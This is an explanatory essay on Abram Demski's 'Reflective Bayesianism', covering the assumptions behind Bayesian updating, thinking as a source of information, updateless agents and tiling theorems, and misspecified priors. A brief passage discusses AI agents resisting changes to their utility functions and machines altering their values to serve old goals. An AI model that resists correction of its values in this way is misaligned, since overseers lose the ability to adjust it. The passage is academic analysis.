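# Abram Demski's "Reflective Bayesianism": what a Bayesian must assume to endorse Bayesian updating

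## What is the difference between using Bayesian reasoning and endorsing it?

Bayesianism is a family of views about rational belief. Its central idea is that beliefs come in degrees, and that these degrees are probabilities. The probabilities belong to the person who holds them rather than to the world, so two people with different information can give different probabilities to rain tomorrow without either making a mistake. Most Bayesians also think people should use a formula called Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities when they get new evidence.

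Abram Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), an essay on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, is about what you would have to believe to think that rule is the right one. Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues that you would have to believe a good deal, much of it doubtful, and that following the rule doesn't commit you to any of it.

### Priors and updating

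A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner has before seeing the evidence in question. An example from Stephen Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) can be told with two coins. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin. There are four possible outcomes (both heads, only Al's heads, only Betty's heads, both tails), and your prior gives each of them 1/4. So your probability that Al's coin landed heads is 1/2, and your probability that at least one coin did is 3/4.

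The coins land behind a curtain, and you then learn from a reliable sign that at least one came up heads. This rules out two tails. The other three outcomes were equally likely before, and the sign was equally likely to appear in each case, so the probability of each rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The probability that Al's coin landed heads is now 2/3, and the probability that both did is 1/3.

In general, if you learn E for certain, you replace your old probability for each hypothesis H with your old *conditional* probability:

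P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

For Al's coin this is 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. Philosophers call the procedure Bayesian updating or conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as one of the subject's two core norms, along with the requirement that your degrees of belief follow the rules of probability.

### Five assumptions

Demski's target is a stronger doctrine, on which *every* rational change of belief is a Bayesian update. "Classical Bayesianism" will serve as its name here. Demski often uses a less flattering one, "dogmatic probabilism", which he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In "Radical Probabilism", the long post of August 2020 to which *Reflective Bayesianism* is a companion, he divides the doctrine into five assumptions:

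1. Beliefs change over time. The reasoner has one set of probabilities now, P₁, another later, P₂, and so on.
2. Beliefs are coherent at each time. At any one moment they obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations change beliefs. Demski's label for this is "empiricism".
4. Observations become certain. Once you have observed something, you give it probability 1.
5. Rigidity. Learning about A leaves your probabilities conditional on A as they were.

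Bayes' rule follows in a few lines. If you observe A between time 1 and time 2, then P₂(A) = 1 by the fourth assumption. Because A is now certain, coherence requires that P₂(B) = P₂(B|A) for any B. By rigidity, P₂(B|A) = P₁(B|A). Therefore P₂(B) = P₁(B|A), which is the Bayesian update. The derivation doesn't use the third assumption, which rules out every other kind of change.

Rigidity is a substantive assumption, as Yablo's second version of the coin story shows. The coins now land side by side on a stage, and you can't tell whose is whose. You see the left one land heads, but a curtain hides the right one before it lands. You have again learned that at least one coin landed heads. But the hidden coin is fair, so the probability of two heads is now 1/2, not 1/3. If "at least one landed heads" is what you learned, then the probability of two heads conditional on it has changed, so the update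 was not rigid.

The orthodox Bayesian will reply that you learned something more specific, that the left coin landed heads, and that conditioning on this gives exactly 1/2. Yablo grants that there is nothing definitively wrong with including how you learned something in the evidence. But he doubts that people can generally do this, because much of what they pick up from a scene is never in a form they could state and reason with.

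Demski is mainly interested in reasoners who change their minds because they have thought for longer. Someone who finishes a hard calculation may have good reason to revise her beliefs even though she has observed nothing new about the world. Demski objects that the third assumption rules out such revisions.

### Simple and reflective belief

You can reason according to all five assumptions without having an opinion on whether they are true. Demski explains this difference with a comparison from mathematical logic.

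Most of ordinary mathematics can be built on a system of axioms for set theory known as ZFC. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the rough statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that no consistent system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. ZFC is such a system, if it is consistent at all. The people who use it nevertheless believe that it is consistent, and Demski remarks that they would stop using it if they seriously doubted this. So they rely on a belief that their axioms cannot supply. (A proof from inside would be poor comfort anyway. An inconsistent theory proves everything, its own consistency included, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain.)

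Such a system also cannot define truth for its own sentences, as Alfred Tarski proved, yet its users talk about what those sentences mean and whether they are true. Demski thinks this becomes awkward when the theory is about rational thought, because its defenders may have to defend it with tools that the theory does not count as rational. His extreme example is the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who admits by the end of his book *Truth and Paradox* that what he has written cannot be true on his own account, and then develops a theory of what one may assert instead.

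Demski therefore distinguishes *simple belief* in a view, which means accepting its explicit claims, from *reflective belief*, which means accepting the further claims that would justify them. A simple Bayesian is an agent that reasons by probability theory and Bayesian updating, whatever it thinks of that method. A reflective Bayesian accepts assumptions that would make the method the right one to use. For convenience, Demski supposes that the reflective Bayesian also updates by Bayes' rule, but he concedes that this is an idealisation, because no actual philosopher can reason in a perfectly Bayesian way.

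The comparison with set theory holds only in part. Gödel proved that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody has a matching theorem that a Bayesian cannot come to approve of Bayesian updating, and Demski does not suggest that there is one. The comparison supports the more modest point that a set of rules is different from the case for following them, so you cannot find that case by inspecting the rules.

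A person can use one theory and endorse another. Demski illustrates this with a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, about three theories of ethics: the rules require us to be consequentialists (who judge acts by their results), good people are deontologists (who follow moral rules), and what works in practice is virtue ethics (which is about having a good character). If all this were true, a consequentialist, who cares about what works, would have to recommend virtue ethics. A virtue ethicist, who looks to good people, would recommend deontology, and a deontologist, who consults the rules, would recommend consequentialism. Demski reserves the term "reflective consistency" for cases in which people endorse the theory they use.

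For Bayesians the examples are more humdrum. A program that multiplies and divides probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, and that represents nothing about its own method, is a simple Bayesian and not a reflective one. A statistician who holds that conditionalization is the ideal, and who revises her opinions about her colleagues by hunch, has the endorsement without the practice. (The second case falls outside Demski's "reflective Bayesian" only because of the simplification above.)

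Demski acknowledges in a footnote that he gives no formal definition of reflective belief. He thinks several definitions are possible, means any of them, and is willing to count any reason for which someone might argue for a position. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he listed some of the options. A definition could require that a justifying argument exists, that the agent would recognise it on hearing it, or that the agent actually recognises it. The choice matters for an agent with limited time to think, since an argument can exist for years before anyone finds it. Demski leaves the choice open, which matters little when asking what would justify Bayesian updating, but more when trying to prove that a given agent does or does not endorse it.

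### Whom the post addresses

Demski uses the phrase "before Radical Probabilism" to describe the version of Bayesian philosophy that is tied to Bayesian updates. Radical probabilism is the view that rational beliefs need not change by Bayesian updating. Jeffrey began to develop it in the 1950s, but Demski explains in a footnote that he doesn't mean the years before that. He mainly means "LessWrong before Logical Induction", that is, before a 2016 theory of how a computable reasoner can hold probabilities about mathematical statements.

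Demski writes that early LessWrong believed reflectively in classical Bayesianism, and so believed simply in the assumptions that would justify it. Few people, if any, believed reflectively in the assumptions. In other words, the community relied on them without having examined them, and could have said little in their defence.

He also suggests how this can happen to intelligent people. For example, a Bayesian is guaranteed to make good decisions eventually if the correct hypothesis is among those the reasoner started with. A careful author states that condition in the theorem, because the argument depends on it. A popularizer then writes that the result holds "under some technical assumptions" without listing them, and readers remember the result but forget that it had conditions. Demski thinks this happens all the time, and that even the original authors may forget their own conditions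 when they aren't thinking hard.

Demski may seem to be attacking a straw man. He anticipates this objection and says he isn't accusing anyone of literally holding the positions he describes. He says they were beliefs "operating in the background" that influenced how people thought about other things. This reply makes his charge hard to test, because a person's sincere denial is no longer strong evidence against it.

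A reader had raised the same worry under "Radical Probabilism", objecting that Demski defined the classical Bayesian too narrowly. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to make Bayesian methods practical, has a technique for updating on uncertain evidence, so the reader argued that even Pearl would not fit Demski's definition. Demski stood by his description. He answered that the usual definition of P(A|B) as a ratio already requires B to be an event to which the reasoner has assigned a probability in advance. He suspected that classical Bayesians see Pearl's technique as a neat trick rather than a reason to rethink how updating works. He had also repeatedly heard in conversation that any uncertain update must ultimately rest on something certain. He acknowledged that his experience was limited and that people do not necessarily write such things down. He added that Jeffrey quotes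 prominent Bayesians who do say them, but Demski had not copied out the quotations.

Demski gives little evidence for his claim about what the LessWrong community used to think. He doesn't quote any LessWrong post that makes one of the mistakes, or trace an actual theorem through the stages of being forgotten. *Reflective Bayesianism* has one worked example, an argument that an agent using updateless decision theory (following the policy that looks best from one's prior) would never want to alter itself. He thinks most people who considered the theory probably believed something like this argument, but he doesn't name any of them.

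The standing of the update rule itself is much better documented, since it is one of the encyclopedia's two core norms. Yet philosophers usually state it as a conditional: *if* you get evidence E, your new probabilities should be your old ones given E. This covers coherence, certainty and rigidity, but not the third assumption, that only observation may change a belief. A philosopher could accept the norm and still allow people to change their minds by thinking. So Demski has the least evidence that anybody held the assumption he most wants people to give up.

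The post's story about forgotten conditions depends on its history being right, but its philosophical question is worth asking either way. Anyone who recommends Bayesian updating as the only rational way to change one's mind should give a reason, and it is fair to ask whether the available reasons are good, regardless of how many people have relied on them.

That question is also narrower than the title might suggest. Demski keeps subjective probability, which he regards as the core of Bayesianism, and outside this essay he prefers not to include updating in the definition of the word. He disputes that Bayesian updates are the only rational changes of belief, and that a reasoner who makes them must want to go on making them, but he does not argue that they are irrational. LessWrong's topic page *Radical Probabilism* describes the departure as rejecting the strong connection between conditional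 probability and updating. Demski told one commenter that "Simple Bayes is the hero of the story", because the simple Bayesian has not accepted the assumptions used to justify updating and so is free to notice that something better may be available.

A reflective Bayesian has no single official justification, but Demski considers five candidates: that her prior is the best one; that she cannot gain information without observing something; that the truth about the world is already among her hypotheses; that, if it is not, one of the hypotheses she can articulate is the best of them; and that her probabilities are calibrated, or could easily become so, meaning that things she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time.

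## Can a Bayesian prefer beliefs, or a way of reasoning, other than its own?

The easiest way to endorse Bayesian updating is to believe that your own prior is the best one. If no other probabilities are better, you should change yours only in response to an observation. Simple mathematics seems to support this belief, although it sounds conceited.

### Why your own prior looks best

Logarithmic scoring rates forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. If that probability was p, the forecaster loses −log₂ p bits. Someone who was certain and right loses nothing, someone who said 1/2 loses one bit, and someone who was certain and wrong loses infinitely many.

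Suppose you give an event X probability 0.7. The loss you expect for yourself is:

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits

A rival who gives X probability 0.5 will lose one bit whatever happens, so you expect her to do worse than you. You expect a rival at 0.9 to lose 1.10 bits, which is worse still. In general, if your probability is p and a rival's is q, you expect her to lose more than you by

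p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q))

which is never negative, and is zero only if q equals p.

In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski expects some readers to use this argument to conclude that a Bayesian must think her own prior is best. He agrees when the alternative is a prior written out in full. If you think that prior is better than yours, you should already have switched to it, or to a third that is better than both.

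But you may not know what the rival's numbers are. Say a well-informed friend will announce her probability for X tomorrow. You think she is equally likely to say 0.9 or 0.5, and you trust her enough to adopt whichever number she gives. If she says 0.9, her expected loss is 0.47 bits, and if she says 0.5, it is 1 bit. The average is about 0.73 bits, which is less than your own expected loss of 0.881 bits. So you prefer her probability to your own today, even though you would reject either 0.9 or 0.5 as a replacement now.

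This is enough to refute "my prior is best". It doesn't yet give you a reason to depart from Bayes' rule, because you can treat your friend's announcement as evidence and condition on it.

### Multiverse frequentism and pre-priors

Demski says that your prior would beat every rival that had made no observations only if it gave the actual frequencies of the different possible universes. He calls the view that it does "multiverse frequentism". If X happened in 70 per cent of universes, a forecaster with no information about which one she was in could not do better than to give X a probability of 0.7.

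Demski has heard one "particularly reflective and self-critical" Bayesian state the idea. He suspects that many people assume something similar about the Solomonoff prior, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives shorter programs more weight. Its designers wanted a prior that was more than one person's opinion. That aim can easily lead people to think that the weights are a fact about universes, which Demski considers a confusion of the map with the territory.

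Other readers will find it crazy to think your beliefs are optimal only because they are yours. This reminded one commenter of the economist Robin Hanson's work on pre-priors, which are beliefs about how you came to have your prior. Suppose a genetic coin toss unconnected with X decides whether people are born giving X a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, and you were born with 0.9. The commenter thought it must be tempting to replace your prior with the average of the priors you could have been born with, here 0.7. This would not be a Bayesian update, since you haven't observed anything new.

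The scoring argument gives you no reason to move to 0.7. Judged by your own 0.9, the expected loss is 0.47 bits if you keep your prior and 0.64 if you move. The numbers are the same as in the story about the friend, but her announcement was informative about X and the coin toss is not. To favour the average, you must already care how things looked before the toss. The commenter wasn't sure that the framework made sense. Demski replied that he had considered including it in the post and might be able to build a better model, but hadn't done so. So pre-priors at most suggest how a non-Bayesian change might be reasonable.

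### Gaining information by thinking

A more modest Bayesian can admit that other people have better probabilities and still hold that she cannot improve her own without observing something. Demski calls her an empiricist. She believes that knowledge is a kind of entanglement with reality, and that she can only become entangled by observing. Turning into a better-informed friend might be a helpful non-Bayesian change, but she can't do it just by thinking.

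Arithmetic seems to be a counterexample. Suppose you want to know whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine whole numbers near 8,000 is prime, and all of those primes are odd, so a reasonable first estimate for an odd number is 0.22. The digits of 8,051 add up to 14, so 3 doesn't divide it, and the estimate rises to 0.33. The last digit rules out 5, which raises it to 0.42, and a quick division rules out 7, which raises it to 0.49. Then you notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). So 8,051 = 83 × 97 and isn't prime. You could have done all of this in your head, without observing anything new.

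(The first three steps moved the estimate away from the truth. They were still sensible steps, just as misleading evidence can still be good evidence.)

A perfectly coherent agent has nothing to learn from the result of a calculation, even if a defender counts that result as an observation, like the number on a calculator's display. On the usual account, probabilities are spread over logically possible worlds, and 83 × 97 is 8,051 in all of them. The agent therefore gave this equation probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on it changes nothing. By the same standard, your 0.22 was already a mistake before you did the calculation. Meeting this standard requires an ability that philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

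So the empiricist is right about logically omniscient agents, for whom thinking is useless, but no such agents exist. Demski says he can't think of a way to justify the empiricist's assumption "except if you really do have unbounded computational resources". The example also counts against multiverse frequentism, since 8,051 is prime in none of the possible universes, rather than in 22 per cent of them.

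The difficulty is much older than LessWrong. In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker theory in which people need not be certain of everything that follows logically from what they know. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thought alone. For example, a chess computer's estimate of who will win can change as it looks further ahead, even though the position on the board is the same. Demski adds the question of what such changes imply for a Bayesian's opinion of her own method.

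Demski's example is a task that involves factoring numbers. Even if you don't know the factors, you can justifiably trust a distribution whose description includes running an accurate factoring algorithm, and prefer it to your own beliefs. A commenter objected that such an algorithm is a flowchart ending in "Yes" or "No", not a probability distribution. Demski conceded that he should have distinguished distributions from descriptions of distributions, but said the important point was that an agent may want to replace its own beliefs with whatever a program outputs.

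The distinction removes the apparent conflict with the scoring argument. Before you factor 8,051, you think there is a 22 per cent chance that it is prime. You therefore expect infinite loss from a distribution that gives "prime" probability 0, because there is a 22 per cent chance that it is certain and wrong. But you expect "whatever an accurate factoring program concludes" to lose nothing, compared with 0.76 bits for your own estimate. The two are the same distribution, but you can't know that until you have run the program. The scoring argument rules out preferring a rival whose probabilities you can see, but not one that you can only describe.

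### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

An agent might also want to change the way it makes decisions. Demski's example is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent updates on what it sees and then picks the best action. An agent following UDT instead keeps using its prior and asks what it would have wanted to commit to doing in its current situation.

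*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an agent following UDT pays even after seeing heads.

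An agent like this already does what it would have committed itself to doing, so it seems to have no reason to alter itself. The naive argument is that the agent can estimate the value of any policy by using its prior to simulate how events might go. It selects the policy with the highest estimated value, so no alternative looks better. Demski finds three mistakes in this argument.

One assumption is that the agent knows what it will do. But it may not, because its future choices depend on calculations it hasn't finished. It might then prefer to commit now to an action it is sure is reasonable, even if its later choice would have been better.

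The argument also treats two kinds of expected value as one. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if 8,051 is prime. An agent that hasn't factored the number may value the ticket at 22 cents. If the agent instead averaged the ticket's value over simulations in which somebody does the arithmetic correctly, it would get zero, because the ticket is worthless in all of them. Demski calls these the "inner" and "outer" expected values, and they can differ whenever the agent is uncertain about mathematics.

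Finally, the argument assumes that no alternative policy has better information, which is the empiricist's assumption again. Suppose someone offers the agent an even bet of $1 on each of a hundred odd numbers near 8,000, and lets it choose "prime" or "not prime" each time. If it always chooses "not prime", it can expect to win about 78 bets and lose 22, for a profit of $56. If it factors each number first, it makes $100. The agent can work this out before factoring any of them, so it can prefer to become something that thinks for longer, even if it doesn't know which bets it will then make.

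### What Demski and colleagues have proved

The mistakes don't show that an updateless agent *will* want to change itself. Demski and others have tried to find conditions under which it won't. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property isn't motivated to get rid of it, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor.

Demski and colleagues start with the later of Dai's two versions, UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot can pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have acted. The two policies are worth the same in a fair world, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though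 it could be indifferent.

This is close to the naive argument, and its authors don't find it very satisfying. An agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for research partners for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can predict exactly. He wants results about agents that cannot predict their successors in detail.

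The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately, which is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again, telling it that this is the second time. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and one of each earns nothing. Green is the better policy, but an agent that thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red will press red.

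One can prove that UDT 1.0 tiles by assuming that such traps never arise. Demski and colleagues do so, and then call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to supposing that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with more specific conditions. UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if:

- each modification changes the response to just one observation, and can't force further modifications;
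- a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then acting in the same way anyway;
- the agent expects its choice of the best action to do at least as well as the best action it could name;
- it is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination;
- it knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will lead to.

The third condition is very demanding. The authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the condition by allowing the agent to be wrong by some amount ε. It follows directly that self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε, if the other conditions hold. The note's stronger results, in which the error averages out to zero as the agent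 learns, need further assumptions about the environment or a commitment to keep exploring it.

The theorems also don't cover the kind of change that Demski had in mind in 2021. In them, each modification writes a particular action into a particular place in the agent's policy, and the agent knows which action that is. "Do whatever a longer calculation outputs" isn't such a modification if the agent doesn't yet know what the calculation will output. So the theorems could hold for an agent that would still prefer to become one that thinks for longer.

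In Demski's next paper, "Communication & Trust" (2025), every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The paper drops the assumption that self-modifying actions are a special class whose effects are known and certain. Demski writes in his notes (abramdemski, 2025) that the project came from an idea of his colleague Scott Garrabrant, who thought that "communication" between instances of a UDT agent might improve the earlier theorems. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

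A harder problem is that UDT relies on its prior throughout. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page warns that in some senses UDT "does not learn". This is especially worrying for logical inductors, a kind of bounded reasoner, because their beliefs can be almost anything before they have had time to think. It is unclear why an agent should honour commitments it would have made in that state.

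Demski and colleagues look for an answer in a variant of counterfactual mugging where the coin's bias is unknown and the predictor lets you watch some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those tosses, UDT uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses you might have seen, UDT ignores them and pays regardless. UDT therefore acts as if it had updated when that is advantageous. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know what should count as an "observation" when an agent has only been thinking.

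By 2026 Demski had made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He plans to study agents that do update, using two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, and he wants to know when the first should trust the second. The problem resembles the one about the friend and her forecast, except that neither party is logically omniscient.

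### Wanting different things

Demski adds that an agent can prefer a different utility function, the measure of how much it wants each outcome, because no law of Bayesian reasoning makes its present one the best. A familiar opposing argument, explained in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that agents should not want to change their utility functions, because their future selves would then produce less of what they value now. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder. Demski accepts that agents will tend to resist arbitrary changes like this, but he thinks they may welcome some others.

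He gives no example, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) does. A machine that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks might each agree to value both equally so that they can trust each other. The paperclip machine may get more paperclips this way than by refusing, but its new self could make further changes that the original would have hated. To guard against this, the original could allow only later changes that its own utility function would approve. But the thumbtack machine will be less willing to trust it if a later change could easily erase the value it now places on thumbtacks.

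This example shows less than Demski claims, since the machine changes its values only because doing so serves its *old* ones. A person who comes to think, on reflection, that she has been wanting the wrong things would illustrate the claim better, but the post doesn't say how to model her.

### Is self-approval worth anything?

Even if someone proved that a realistic Bayesian would choose to remain one, the argument would be circular, because the Bayesian would be using her own method to approve of it. Demski defends such arguments in *Circular Reasoning* (August 2024). He thinks they are logically valid, though they won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the conclusion. They can even provide slight evidence, because a belief system might have turned out to undermine itself. For example, if the Bible described itself as the work of a deceitful God, a believer could not use it to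 support her faith as she does.

By this standard the scoring argument provides no evidence, because every coherent prior gives itself a better expected score than its fully stated rivals, whether it assigns X probability 0.7 or 0.01. Tiling is a better test because a way of reasoning can fail it, and Demski says that most existing decision theories do. Even so, more than one way of reasoning might pass. He accepts that coherence can rule out some systems of belief without determining which of the others to adopt.

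In a footnote, Demski suggests that for Yudkowsky, a full tiling result for a reflective Bayesian would also answer the regress argument, which says that every justification needs another. A commenter thought Demski dismissed the main alternative, foundationalism, too quickly. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no further support once you fully understand them, even if they aren't obvious at first. If Bayesian updating rested on such beliefs, it wouldn't need to be justified by its own standards. But "my prior is best" is a poor candidate for such a belief, since understanding it properly means noticing that your friend may know more than you do.

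## What happens when none of the agent's hypotheses is true?

A Bayesian who admits that her prior may be poor can still argue that evidence will correct it. If she gives the truth any nonzero probability, she will come to believe it once she has seen enough evidence. This argument works only if the truth is among her hypotheses, an assumption that statisticians call *realizability* and game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

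Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and you start at even odds. A head is twice as likely if the true figure is 2/3, so each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them. After any series of flips, the odds on 2/3 are 2^(heads − tails) to 1. If 2/3 is right, 100 flips will typically produce about 33 more heads than tails, and the odds on it will be more than 8 billion to 1. From then on you will bet almost exactly as you would if you knew the answer.

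In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski grants that this is a much stronger guarantee than a simple Bayesian has. His doubts are about the assumption.

A Bayesian can't tell from her own confidence whether one of her hypotheses is true, as the assumption requires. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to eventually arriving at the truth. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that she is just as certain when the truth isn't among her hypotheses.

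### Must the universe be intelligible?

Demski's most charitable reading of realizability is that it expresses a belief in an intelligible universe. He describes three versions:

- *Computationalism*: everything physical is computable, so it is enough to consider every computer program as a possible universe.
- *Set-theory-ism*: physics may have uncomputable parts, but anything real has a description in ZFC.
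- *Mathematicalism*: anything real has some mathematical description, though no single system of axioms covers everything.

Demski used to believe the third, because he couldn't see what the alternative would mean. He still thinks the usefulness of mathematics for describing the universe is strong evidence that the universe is mathematical. But he now regards this as something we found out about our universe that could have been otherwise.

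One commenter found this hard to accept, because surely the universe is some precise way and some formal system could describe it. Another replied, without being confident of it, that any particular system leaves something out, such as the truth about its own sentences, and that the universe might be one of the things left out. The first commenter thought a further system could always describe whatever the previous one missed. Someone else suggested that nobody has yet put the passage of time or conscious experience into mathematics. The discussion didn't settle the question.

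I doubt that much depends here on whether the universe has a mathematical description, because a Bayesian also needs that description to be among the hypotheses she can actually use.

### The agent is part of the world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that the agent can't count on one of her hypotheses being true, because she is part of the world she models. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include her, and therefore the model itself, so it would need to be as big as she is.

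A Bayesian agent might know the laws of physics and how the universe began, which could take little memory to store. But she could work out the consequences only roughly, and she needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes an observation to tell how far that observation should change her mind.

Realizability is also a problem when the world contains other agents. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, each trying to win and each able to predict the other perfectly. If the first is going to play rock, the second will play paper, but then the first will foresee this and play scissors. They can't both predict correctly and both play to win, so realizability is logically impossible here, not just unlikely.

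Game theorists avoid this problem by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Demski and Garrabrant object that this only gives the players knowledge of their world, when the problem was to explain how they could learn it.

The same difficulty affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

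A solution exists for idealised agents. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Bayesian agents with access to one can include each other among their hypotheses, so agents in a shared world can have a grain of truth. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, but they see its need for unbounded computation as a serious limitation, since no agent that could exist would have it.

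### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The Bayesian can make a weaker claim, that one of her hypotheses is the best of those she has. Someone whose hypotheses are computer programs, as in the Solomonoff prior, can say that one program predicts the universe best without saying that the universe is a program. Demski finds this much more plausible, and thinks it preserves most of the theoretical benefits.

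But there may be no best hypothesis. If the earlier coin, which you think lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, is in fact fair, the odds are still 2^(heads − tails) to 1, but the difference between heads and tails is now a random walk with no overall direction. Such a walk returns to zero infinitely often, so you never settle on either hypothesis. Each time it returns, you are back at even odds, and the next flip takes you to 2 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis or the other.

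Your odds are also rarely close to even. After 100 flips, the average gap between heads and tails is about 8, which gives odds of 256 to 1. You have a 48 per cent chance of being at least that confident in a false hypothesis. If you get 60 heads, the odds are about a million to 1.

This makes your predictions worse. If you are nearly certain that the probability of heads is 2/3, you lose 0.585 bits when the coin lands heads and 1.585 when it lands tails, an average of 1.085 bits a flip. If you stayed at even odds between the hypotheses, you would give heads a probability of 1/2 and lose exactly 1 bit a flip. Over the first 100 flips, you lose about 5 bits more on average by updating than by ignoring the evidence. Demski says you would do better to settle at even odds, or better still to add "fair coin" to your hypotheses, though neither change is a Bayesian update.

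Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false comes to favour those closest to the truth. They measure distance by the extra loss you should expect from using a hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For the fair coin, both hypotheses are 0.085 bits away, so they tie. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that several hypotheses can survive such a tie, and that the Bayesian's probabilities need not then converge in any sense.

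A larger set of hypotheses can fail too. Suppose you consider every bias from 0 to 1 and start with them all equally likely. This gives you Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The rule works well for a fair coin. Demski's counterexample is a sequence of 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads, with each run five times as long as the last. At the ends of the first four runs, the rule gives heads probabilities of 0.86, 0.19, 0.83 and 0.17. The probability will keep swinging between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever.

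### Can the Bayesian mend her prior?

The obvious remedy is to add the missing hypothesis. If "fair coin" had started with the same probability as the other two, then after 54 heads in 100 flips it would be about 23 times as probable as 2/3. A prior that allowed for long runs would handle Demski's other sequence. He could then invent a new counterexample, and he isn't sure who would win if this continued.

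Conditioning can't add a hypothesis you didn't think of at the start, because it never raises a probability from zero. You could reserve some probability for "none of the above", but Gelman and Shalizi deny that this is a small technical fix. You would need to say how likely your data are if all your hypotheses are wrong, and your answer would generally affect your conclusions substantially.

They recommend testing the model against the data instead. In a study of American voters, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so they let the effect vary. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that a model was true. They used Bayesian methods within each model and their own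 judgement to decide when to replace it.

A reader raised a different objection with Demski, that both hypotheses are equally wrong only if the coin is *exactly* fair. If the probability of heads is 0.500001, the 2/3 hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth and eventually wins. But the expected surplus of heads grows by only two per million flips, so it takes about 250 billion flips to match the typical size of chance fluctuations. Once the agent has converged on 2/3, its best hypothesis, its predictions are worse than when it started, with an average log loss of about 1.085 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for even odds.

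The problem also arises in samples of practical size. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) write that the Bayesian method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They compared two hypotheses about a fair coin, one putting the probability of heads at 0.42 and the other at 0.6. The first is closer to the truth, so its probability approaches 1 in the long run. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis had a probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets.

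Yang and Zhu are mainly interested in evolutionary trees, where biologists compare simplified models that are all false to some degree. Bayesian analyses in this field often give a tree a probability close to 100 per cent, even when different models of evolution support conflicting trees. Yang and Zhu suggest that competition between nearly equally wrong models may be a major cause of these extreme probabilities.

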